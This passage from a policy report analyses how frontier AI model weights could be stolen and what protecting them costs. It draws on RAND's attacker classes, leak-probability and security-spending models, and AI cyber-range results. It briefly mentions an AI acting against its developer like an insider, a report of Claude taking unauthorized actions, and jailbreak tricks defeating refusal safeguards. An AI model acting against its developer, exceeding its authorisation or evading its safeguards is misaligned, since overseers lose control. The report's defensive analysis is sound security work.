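Deterrence also fails if hackers steal a copy without the holder's knowledge, because the holder never decided to leak and the mark identifies the victim instead of the thief. Tracing may still help the developer find the breach, and the threat of liability could persuade holders to spend more on security beforehand. *Can Technology Prevent Leaks* (2015), a law article about US government secrets, argues that the authorities should rely more on technology that blocks leaks, in addition to the threat of punishment. Blocking can work even against people who don't fear punishment, including thieves.

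In the simple model, marks lower only the part of p that comes from deliberate leaks. Suppose deliberate leaks account for half of each holder's 1 per cent yearly risk, and marks prevent four-fifths of them. Then p falls to 0.6 per cent, and the chance of a leak among 100 holders over two years falls from 87 to 70 per cent. Cutting the number of holders to ten would lower that chance much more, to 18 per cent even without marks.

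### Holders of the weights and users of an interface

Customers who use a model through an interface do not count towards N, because they never receive a copy of the weights. With three holders, the formula gives a 6 per cent chance of a leak over two years, whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Giving the weights to 97 more organisations would raise that chance to 87 per cent.

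Customers create other risks. Any of them might find a flaw in the interface that exposes the weights, but they all use the same interface, so this risk belongs mostly in q. It may grow with the number of people looking for flaws, though probably less than proportionally, because many will try the same things and the developer can fix the flaws they find. Customers can also copy the model's abilities through distillation, which the formula leaves out because no copy of the weights leaves a holder.

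More customers can increase N indirectly. Serving them takes more computers, and a developer that runs out of space may put copies of the weights in data centres run by other companies. If this raises the number of holders from three to ten, the chance of a leak over two years rises from 6 to 18 per cent, even though no customer receives the weights.

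## What weights are worth to a thief and what protection costs

The formulas for leaks took each holder's yearly risk as given. Part of that risk depends on how much a thief expects to gain, because nobody would spend millions of dollars stealing a model if an equal one will soon be free to download. The developer has to decide how much to spend on preventing theft.

### The thief's calculation

A thief who weighs gains against costs will attack if

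S × V > C + F

S is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and V is what the weights are worth to the thief, minus the expense of running the model. C is the cost of the attempt. F is the expected penalty, which is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. For a thief with a 10 per cent chance of getting weights worth $100 million, an attempt is worthwhile only if C and F total less than $10 million.

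Better security can lower S or raise C and F, but it may not stop a thief who can keep trying. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the thief needs 1/S attempts on average and pays an average total of (C + F)/S. Theft is worthwhile if V exceeds that total, which is the same condition as before. If V still exceeds the total after a developer improves its security, a patient thief will keep attacking and probably succeed eventually. The improvement still delays the theft, which helps because V usually falls over time.

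### What criminals, rivals and states could gain

A criminal could try to sell access to the stolen model for less than the developer charges, but would first need somewhere to run it. The blogger Zvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. He thinks some closed models may be about as large. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size needs at least 28 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each. The criminal would also need engineers who can divide the model among the chips and write software for an unfamiliar architecture.

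Customers would have little reason to buy from a thief. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot charges half as much for that model as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored the two models 55 and 58, respectively. Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia could not compete on price, because it lacks chips and economies of scale. An unreleased model that outperformed everything on sale might be an exception, but the developer could release it and undercut the thief.

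A criminal could also use the model privately, for instance to break into companies, but an open model may be good enough for that. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared models on a simulated attack on a corporate network. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for such work at the time, got as far as Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5. A run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Such a criminal gains from stealing closed weights only if the stolen model can do something that no open model can.

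The remaining option is to sell the weights to a government. Banerjee suggests that a state might pay more than $100 million, but offers no calculation and doubts that the weights would be worth much if open models are only a couple of months behind.

A rival company could use stolen weights in its own research, or train a new model on their outputs without the limits and monitoring that paying customers face. But a company at the frontier will probably have an equal model of its own within months, and one far behind may lack the chips to benefit much. F is also high for a company within reach of the courts, because it could lose a lawsuit as well as investors and customers. Distillation through the public interface offers some of the same benefit at less risk.

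A state may value the model for espionage, surveillance or weapons research, regardless of its market value. By stealing it, the state also avoids using the chips needed to train one. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in July 2026 that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without US chips. If he is right, theft would be one way for China to get around its chip shortage, though the shortage would still limit how many copies it could run.

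Banerjee notes that a developer would tighten its security after discovering a theft, so a state might get only one chance and prefer to save it for a more valuable model. But Banerjee also thinks a state might get many chances, because security is hard. Someone who wants to publish the weights on principle needs neither chips nor customers, so none of this applies to them, but Banerjee considers such a theft very unlikely.

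### How quickly the value falls

A stolen model loses much of its value once anyone can download an equal one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long that takes. For each major open-weight release, it finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from a US company, was then 177 days behind.

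Other estimates are longer. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months for early 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. Estimates for the same model also vary with the method. Raschka put Kimi K3 95 days behind at release, while Zvi, who suspected that it did better on benchmarks than in practical work, guessed six months.

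Stolen weights don't lose all their value as soon as an equally capable open model appears. The newsletter Interconnects notes that many people still pay for the most intelligent closed model despite the progress of open ones. But the developer's next model may overtake the stolen one before an open model matches it, and the thief's copy will not improve unless the thief can train it further.

Dangerous abilities may stay scarce for longer. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based that estimate on a set of cybersecurity tests. In July, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

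One of these abilities spread within months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected defenders. Within five months, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. Until then, a thief with Mythos Preview would have had abilities that no open model offered. Even a few weeks with the model could do lasting harm, since intruders may keep their access to a network long after other people have equal tools.

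Unreleased models also keep their value longer. Raschka counts the lag from a closed model's public release and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Someone who steals a model four months before its release therefore gets four months more than the usual lag. Banerjee gives the example of an internal model that makes AI research five times faster. A thief could use it to build better models that would still be useful after the stolen one was out of date.

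### An example with invented figures

Suppose a stolen model is worth $10 million a month to a thief until an equal open model appears, and nothing afterwards. The thief needs one month to get it running. An attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, costs $5 million and carries an expected penalty of $2 million, so the value of a successful theft, V, must exceed 7/0.2 = $35 million for the attempt to be worthwhile. These figures are invented, but the assumed lags before an equal open model appears, 3 months for general work and 6.5 months for cyberattacks, roughly match Raschka's and Barry's estimates.

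| When stolen, and for what use | Months of use before an equal open model | Value (V) | Worth attempting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month after release, general work | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | $10 million | No |
| One month after release, cyberattacks | 6.5 − 1 − 1 = 4.5 | $45 million | Yes |
| Four months before release, general work | 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 | $60 million | Yes |
| Four months before release, cyberattacks | 4 + 6.5 − 1 = 9.5 | $95 million | Yes |

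If better security halves the chance of success to 10 per cent, theft is worthwhile only if V exceeds $70 million, as it does only in the last row. Deterring that theft too would require a chance of success below about 7 per cent. For a state that values the same model ten times as highly, the chance would have to be below 0.7 per cent.

The model in the first row resembles a game protected by Denuvo, whose publisher had little revenue left to lose to piracy twelve weeks after release. A developer could reasonably relax the protection of such a model as it ages, as long as it has no dangerous ability that open models still lack.

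### How much a developer should spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed a simple way to decide how much to spend on protecting information. Let L be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. Let S(z) be the chance that an attack succeeds after the company has spent z on extra security. With no extra spending, the expected loss is S(0) × L. The company should choose z to make the following as large as possible:

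(S(0) − S(z)) × L − z

The net benefit of security spending is the reduction in expected loss minus the amount spent. It is largest when the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected loss.

The best amount depends on how quickly security spending lowers the risk. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions. In one of them, each extra dollar removes the same small fraction, a, of the risk that remains:

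S(z) = S(0) × e^(−az)

Let x = a × S(0) × L, the expected loss that the first dollar prevents. For any x above 1, the best amount to spend is the expected loss times ln(x)/x.

| Loss prevented by the first dollar (x) | Best spending as a share of expected loss |
|---|---|
| $1 or less | 0 |
| $1.50 | 27 per cent |
| $2.72 | 37 per cent |
| $10 | 23 per cent |
| $100 | 5 per cent |

When x is low, security does too little to be worth buying, and when x is high, a small amount removes most of the risk. The share peaks at 1/e, or about 37 per cent, when x equals e, about 2.72. Gordon and Loeb proved that the same ceiling applies to their other family of functions.

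The ceiling on protection spending is a share of the expected loss, which can be much smaller than the value of the weights. If a theft would cost a developer $10 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of happening, the expected loss is $500 million and the ceiling is about $184 million.

The 37 per cent ceiling does not always hold, however. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found functions that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and justify spending almost 50 per cent of the expected loss. With one technical condition relaxed, the figure could approach 100 per cent. This can happen when a fixed sum removes nearly all the risk. Suppose the expected loss is $100 million and every $9 million of spending removes another tenth of the original risk. Each $9 million then saves $10 million, so the company should keep spending until it has removed all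 the risk, for a total of $90 million.

Gordon and Loeb also assumed that extra security has no fixed costs, but a developer must pay for much of an isolated computing cluster before it protects anything. They excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, because people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster. The 37 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much to spend on protecting a model that could help someone cause a disaster.

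### Losses that fall on other people

The formula counts only the company's own losses. If a thief used stolen weights to attack hospitals or banks, most of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the developer's security. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the US president's Council of Economic Advisers warned that companies can rationally spend less on cybersecurity than would be best for society, because they don't bear the harm to others.

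Suppose, again with invented figures, that the expected loss from theft is $100 million for the developer and $900 million for everyone else, and that every $20 million spent on security halves the remaining risk.

| Losses counted | Best spending | Share of the risk left | Expected loss left, for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | $36 million | 29 per cent | $288 million |
| Everyone's | $102 million | 3 per cent | $29 million |

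A developer that counts only its own losses stops spending on protection at $36 million, because another dollar would save it less than a dollar. That dollar would still reduce everyone's combined losses by about ten dollars. Spending the extra $66 million would prevent about $260 million of expected losses, but the developer would receive only a tenth of that saving.

Governments could narrow the gap by requiring stronger security or by making developers pay for the harm. Zvi quotes Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Liability would work poorly for stolen weights if nobody discovered the theft or could trace the harm to it. A developer may also choose to consider other people's losses, but it then bears costs that less careful rivals avoid.

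### What protection costs in practice

Much of the burden of protecting weights is lost time. In November 2026 Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purpose was to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

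Outsiders cannot easily check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training begins. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the October filing for its stock market listing, where it warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The post concedes that the schedule probably changed, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

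Security work also takes staff away from other projects. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models. It was then moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that earlier in the year the company had reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams had paused work on new features. Only part of this effort was for protecting weights, so these numbers overstate how many staff that protection took from other work.

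Isolation slows everyday research. Researchers on a closed network may need approval to install a program or move results elsewhere, and if fewer people can access the weights, fewer can help when something goes wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic is also building highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and replacing outside software with its own. Mathur reports that Anthropic's model Claude is speeding up the software work, so AI may be lowering some of the costs of security.

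Restricted access can also hinder outside scrutiny. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, but Zvi writes that they have not fully done so, partly because protecting their intellectual property makes such access expensive and inconvenient to provide.

These costs would probably be higher at security level 5 (SL5), the top level on RAND's scale, meant to stop the most capable states. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for data centre standards that are "productivity-optimised" as well as secure. A company would find it hard to adopt a standard that slowed its research too much if its competitors did not adopt it too.

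### Whether a short lead is worth protecting

If open models are only months behind, strong security may look like poor value. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had made it impossible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. Uren was discussing access to Mythos Preview, not the theft of its weights, but the same reasoning applies to theft. The release of GLM-5.3 soon afterwards supports this argument.

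The six-week delay shows that protecting a short lead can use up much of it. Suppose a developer leads by 13 weeks, roughly Raschka's figure, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. A six-week delay preserves at least as much of the lead as it gives up only if it lowers the chance of theft by at least 6/13, or 46 percentage points. Few security measures could do that. But if the same work also protects the next three models, it needs to lower the risk for each of the four by only about 12 points. A developer that releases several models a year is protecting a continuing lead, even though each model stays ahead for only a few months.

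The case for strong security depends on what people can do during those months. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If someone had stolen the weights in April, attackers could have begun looking for the same flaws at about the same time. The five-month head start was clearly useful, although Anthropic has an interest in presenting its limited release as a success, and finding a flaw does not mean every user has installed the fix.

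A few months could matter even more if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Zvi wrote of the shrinking gap that "the months are denser now". If research moved five times faster, a three-month lead would equal 15 months of progress at the old pace. A thief with the same model could also speed up their own research, as far as their chips allowed. This is also why Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

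The first argument is stronger for an ordinary released model, because a thief gains little and the weights soon lose value. The second is stronger for an unreleased model that speeds up research or has a dangerous ability that open models lack. A developer may not know which model that will be, and it cannot build an isolated data centre in the few weeks between discovering the ability and needing to protect it. It therefore has to pay for much of the protection before it can tell whether the lead will be worth the cost.

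## Who might steal weights and what experts think they could do

How much protection a developer needs depends on who is trying to steal its weights. An amateur may give up after a few days, while an intelligence agency can target one company for years and combine hacking with bribery and burglary. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gives the most detailed public ranking of these attackers, but AI models have since made some kinds of hacking much cheaper.

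### Six possible thieves

| Who | Likely aim | Access at the start | Protection most likely to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Curiosity, attention or publishing the weights | The public website and service | Prompt software updates, strong logins and careful configuration |
| Criminal groups | Money from extortion, resale or other crimes the model could help with | The same, plus leaked passwords | Fewer ways into the network, constant monitoring and limits on outgoing data |
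| Rival companies | A better model of their own | A customer account | Monitoring of heavy use, contracts and lawsuits |
| Company insiders | Money, revenge, a cause or loyalty to a foreign state | Permission to use or manage the weights | Few authorised people, approval by a second person and software that does not allow copying |
| Cloud providers' staff | The same as other insiders | The buildings and machines that hold the weights | Encryption that hides the weights from the machine's owner, and strict control of physical access |
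| States | Military, intelligence or economic advantage | Any of the above, plus software flaws that nobody else knows about | Isolated networks, trusted suppliers and many independent layers of defence |

A single theft can involve several of these groups. A state can recruit an engineer, and a criminal who steals an employee's password gets that employee's access. RAND notes that measures against dishonest employees therefore also work against outsiders who pose as employees.

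The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. A developer cannot lock out everyone, because someone has to run the model, but it can let most employees use the weights without being able to copy them. Cloud staff are harder to control, since another company hires and supervises them. Under RAND's third security level, a developer's suppliers should be as secure as the developer itself.

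Rival companies can distil a model instead of stealing it. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that AI companies based in China were running "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns against US developers, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*.

An AI system that acted against its developer would resemble an insider, because it would start with whatever access the developer had given it.

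### How RAND arrived at its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to its report's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two insider-threat specialists.

The team used these interviews and published sources to compile 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights. It included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several said it had happened in secret. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38.

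The methods of stealing weights fall into nine categories. Four are mostly conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing logins, undermining access controls and bypassing them. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation. The other four are unusual access to data or networks (for example, by picking up a machine's electromagnetic emissions), physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers' products, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

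The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND showed them the draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or verbal opinions instead of scores. RAND therefore describes the final figures as a rough "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. Nobody has tested the figures against a record of actual attempts.

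### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its attacker classes operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). The table gives the most resources each class could put into one operation and its estimated chance of success with three of the 38 methods. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside world.

| Class | Resources for one operation | Finding and using a zero-day | Bribing or recruiting someone | Reaching an air-gapped network |
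|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person for several days, $1,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One person for several weeks, $10,000 | 20–40% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| OC3: criminal groups and insiders | Ten people for several months, $1 million | 60–80% | 60–80% | 20–40% |
| OC4: standard state operations | 100 people for a year, $10 million | Over 80% | 60–80% | 20–40% |
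| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 people for several years, $1 billion | Over 80% | Over 80% | 60–80% |

Insiders are in OC3 even though they may have little money or hacking skill, because they start with access that outsiders lack. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a few OC5 operations.

In the full table, OC5 attackers get the highest possible score, over 80 per cent, for 20 of the 38 methods. Amateurs score above 40 per cent for only three: exploiting software the target has not updated, tricking employees, and using exposed passwords. For nine methods (RAND's text counts eight), OC1 to OC3 all get the lowest score and at least one of the state classes scores higher. These methods include placing an agent in a job at the company and breaking in with weapons.

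RAND counts an attack as successful if it helps the thief get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. These percentages are therefore not the chance of losing the weights. RAND also assumes the victim is an average technology company with only basic security, so the scores are too high for a well-protected developer. But each score is for a single operation. An attacker with a 30 per cent chance each time has a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

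RAND gives several reasons why its scores might be too low. Capable attackers probably have methods that the experts have never heard of. Costs can also be misleading. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one can use it again for much less. Some experts' estimates may instead be too high, since people who work in security have professional reasons to emphasise threats. The scores are least certain for states, the most dangerous attackers, because the experts' estimates agreed much less closely for them than for OC1 to OC3.

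### Five levels of protection

RAND matched each attacker class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop OC3 attackers. RAND also listed the minimum measures it thought each level would need, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Meant to stop | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, logins that need more than a password, regular software updates |
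| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, encryption keys in a dedicated system, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Few people with access, software that lets them use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard state operations | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
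| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, key hardware checked by mathematical proof, exceptionally reliable suppliers, eight independent layers |

Adding security layers can make theft much harder if the layers are independent. An attacker with an 80 per cent chance of getting past each layer has a 64 per cent chance of getting past two, a 41 per cent chance of getting past four and a 17 per cent chance of getting past eight. These figures are illustrative and do not hold if one bribed administrator can switch off several layers at once.

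RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the measures SL5 requires did not exist yet, and RAND expected developers to need help from national security agencies. It recommended developing devices for AI, similar to hardware security modules, that would let a model serve customers without exposing its weights. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" stop the attackers they are meant to stop, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this.

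The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 required but disagreed about the higher levels. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which Nevo later illustrated with the 100-bit-a-second connection. Some considered these limits extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would do little except hinder legitimate work.

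### Why ideas are harder to confine

RAND later applied the same approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI models or make them cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes 44 attack vectors and five insight security levels. The levels add to the protection of the weights, which can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

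A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its ideas are spread across documents and people's heads. A researcher might reveal one in a conversation, at a conference or by leaving a screen visible. Ideas are also much smaller than weights. Over a 100-bit-per-second connection, a thief would need centuries to copy a one-terabyte model but only four minutes to copy a 3,000-character page of notes.

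The experts in this study rated attacks through recruitment, careless talk and other human weaknesses as highly feasible for every attacker class, including amateurs. In the study of weights, bribery had the lowest score for amateurs. An employee who would never copy a protected file might still explain a new training method to a friend at another company.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their work requires. The Manhattan Project did this, although Fuchs and Hall still knew enough to be useful to the Soviet Union. Compartmentalisation also slows research, because people cannot combine ideas they do not know about. At the two highest levels, a developer might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication and put them in shielded buildings.

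Stolen methods can make the secrecy of the weights less valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power as the leader to match its performance. Learning the leader's methods could remove most of that disadvantage and help the developer build an equal model without copying the weights. Building one would take longer than running a stolen model, but the developer could also use the methods in its next model.

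### Whether weights in use could survive two years

Experts disagree about whether any developer could keep the weights of a working model from a top-priority state effort. In 2024, some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. One demanding goal is an 80 to 90 per cent chance that the weights stay private for two years. If the risk is constant, meeting that goal means limiting the chance of theft to between 5 and 11 per cent a year.

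Optimists argue that the problem is mainly engineering and money. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility for running trained models and concludes that one could be built now with proven technologies. The design divides the facility into separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. It also uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components. In an essay for the US think tank IFP, several people who worked on the 2024 study have proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

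Sceptics point out that an OC5 operation may involve 1,000 people and $1 billion. The attackers can wait for an employee with money problems, tamper with equipment before delivery, or use a method that is not on RAND's list. Sceptics also expect companies to refuse complete isolation and strict control of suppliers, then adopt weaker measures that they describe as equivalent. Even a company that followed every rule could lose its weights through a weakness the rules did not cover.

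The two sides are partly considering different systems. RAND's proposed secure data centre would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trials. A commercial service has to connect to millions of customers, and its developer changes the software constantly. RAND's data centre also hasn't been built, and RAND's next recommendation is to start detailed design and prototyping.

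For weights in ordinary commercial use, the sceptics have the stronger case. A secure data centre protects only the copy inside it, and the developer also needs copies for training, research and internal use. A thief can target the least secure copy. A model that ran only in a few isolated facilities might be much safer, but it would need protection from its first day of training.

### AI as a tool for attackers

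RAND warned in 2024 that its scores could change quickly for some methods, including tricking employees and finding flaws in AI software. AI models have since become much better at attacking networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had designed, on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

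Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate sections for office work, administration and research, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI gave the models nothing but the goal of gaining administrative control of the research section, and that they did original security research to reach it.

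| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is good evidence (at the 95 per cent confidence level) that it would succeed at least 78 per cent of the time under the same conditions.

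Those conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security team was there to detect and respond to intrusions. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise", though the models still had no login details. One Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked the latest fixes.

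The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But the NCSC also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test stopped at administrative control. To steal weights, an attacker would still have to find them, decrypt them if necessary and move a very large file out without triggering an alarm.

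Models have also improved rapidly on other tests, though they succeeded less completely. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". This suggests that the best human specialists could still do things that GPT-6 Astra could not, at least with the time and tools Irregular allowed.

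The public versions of these models have safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new trick had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, someone who tried eight would have about an even chance that at least one worked. But a full attack would need help at many steps, and OpenAI restricts accounts that look risky.

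Attackers can get around such controls by using open-weight models. In July, AISI estimated that these models were four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, they could match GPT-6.2 Astra's performance by mid-2027.

This matters for RAND's scale, which assumes that skilled attacks need skilled people. In 2024 an OC1 attacker was one person with limited expertise, a few days and $1,000. That budget would now pay for five typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs, if the person could get the model without its safeguards. A developer's security level depends on which attackers it can stop, so a developer with every measure on the 2024 list for SL3 may no longer be at SL3.

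AI probably helps states less than it helps other attackers, because the most capable states could already find zero-days and employ large teams. It may still let them attack more targets at once. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. AI does little to help a thief get past a guard or arrange a secret meeting with an engineer.

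Real attacks have been less dramatic than the tests. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reported that criminals were using automated attack programs at low cost, often with open models. These programs mostly exploited simple mistakes, such as leaked or default passwords. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reported that, in the NCSC's annual figures, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive messages and misused accounts. A developer that has fixed these basic problems is safer than most of the victims.

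### The warning about encryption

RAND's experts gave even OC5 attackers only a 40 to 60 per cent chance of exploiting a weakness in the encryption or login methods behind an access control system. That estimate became less reliable on 2 December 2026, when the NSA told operators of national security systems to replace older encryption immediately. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that put existing systems at risk.

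The NSA did not name the companies or the encryption methods, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the discovery behind its warning is. A joint statement by US agencies the same day played down the immediate danger. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on two newer standards, which independent cryptographers judged would take far too much computation to use. An official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery.

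The NSA also said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read once they had the means. A thief could do this with an encrypted copy of a model, but the weights might be out of date by the time the thief could decrypt them. The greater danger for a frontier model would be a flaw that attackers could use immediately, for example to forge the digital signatures that computers rely on to recognise authorised users and genuine software. Storm-0558 used a single stolen signing key to reach 22 organisations, but an attacker who could forge signatures would not need to steal a key.

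Replacing encryption can be slow. Sabin notes that some equipment keeps the same protection for its whole working life, as the Nintendo Switch did with its faulty start-up code. AI developers may also have become more attractive targets. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility of thieves stealing new code-breaking methods from the AI companies that discover them.

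### Whether defenders can find the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers discover them, as those with early access to Mythos Preview did. The encryption warning is another example, because the companies told the government before any known attack. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer of 2026, while nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

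Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, nevertheless argued in September that AI would favour attackers for now, because defenders could not use it as freely. Unlike attackers, companies have to make sure that a fix, or an AI system controlling their network, does not interrupt services their customers depend on. The NCSC still expects AI to become the best defence against automated attacks eventually.

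Finding most of a network's flaws may not be enough to keep an attacker out. Suppose a network has 20 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the defender has a 95 per cent chance of fixing each before the attacker finds it. The attacker then has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one first. If the defender's chance of fixing each flaw in time rises to 99 per cent, the attacker's chance falls to 18 per cent. Independent layers of defence help because the attacker then needs a working flaw in each one.

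AI developers are better placed than most defenders to find and fix software flaws. They can use their strongest models on their own networks months before anyone else has them, and they control much of the software that handles the weights. They have less control over the chips, cloud systems and other products they buy, and have to wait for suppliers to fix those. Fixing software flaws also doesn't prevent bribery. RAND's experts thought a criminal group would have a 60 to 80 per cent chance of successfully using bribery at an ordinary technology company.

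## Experiments on copying a model out of a running service

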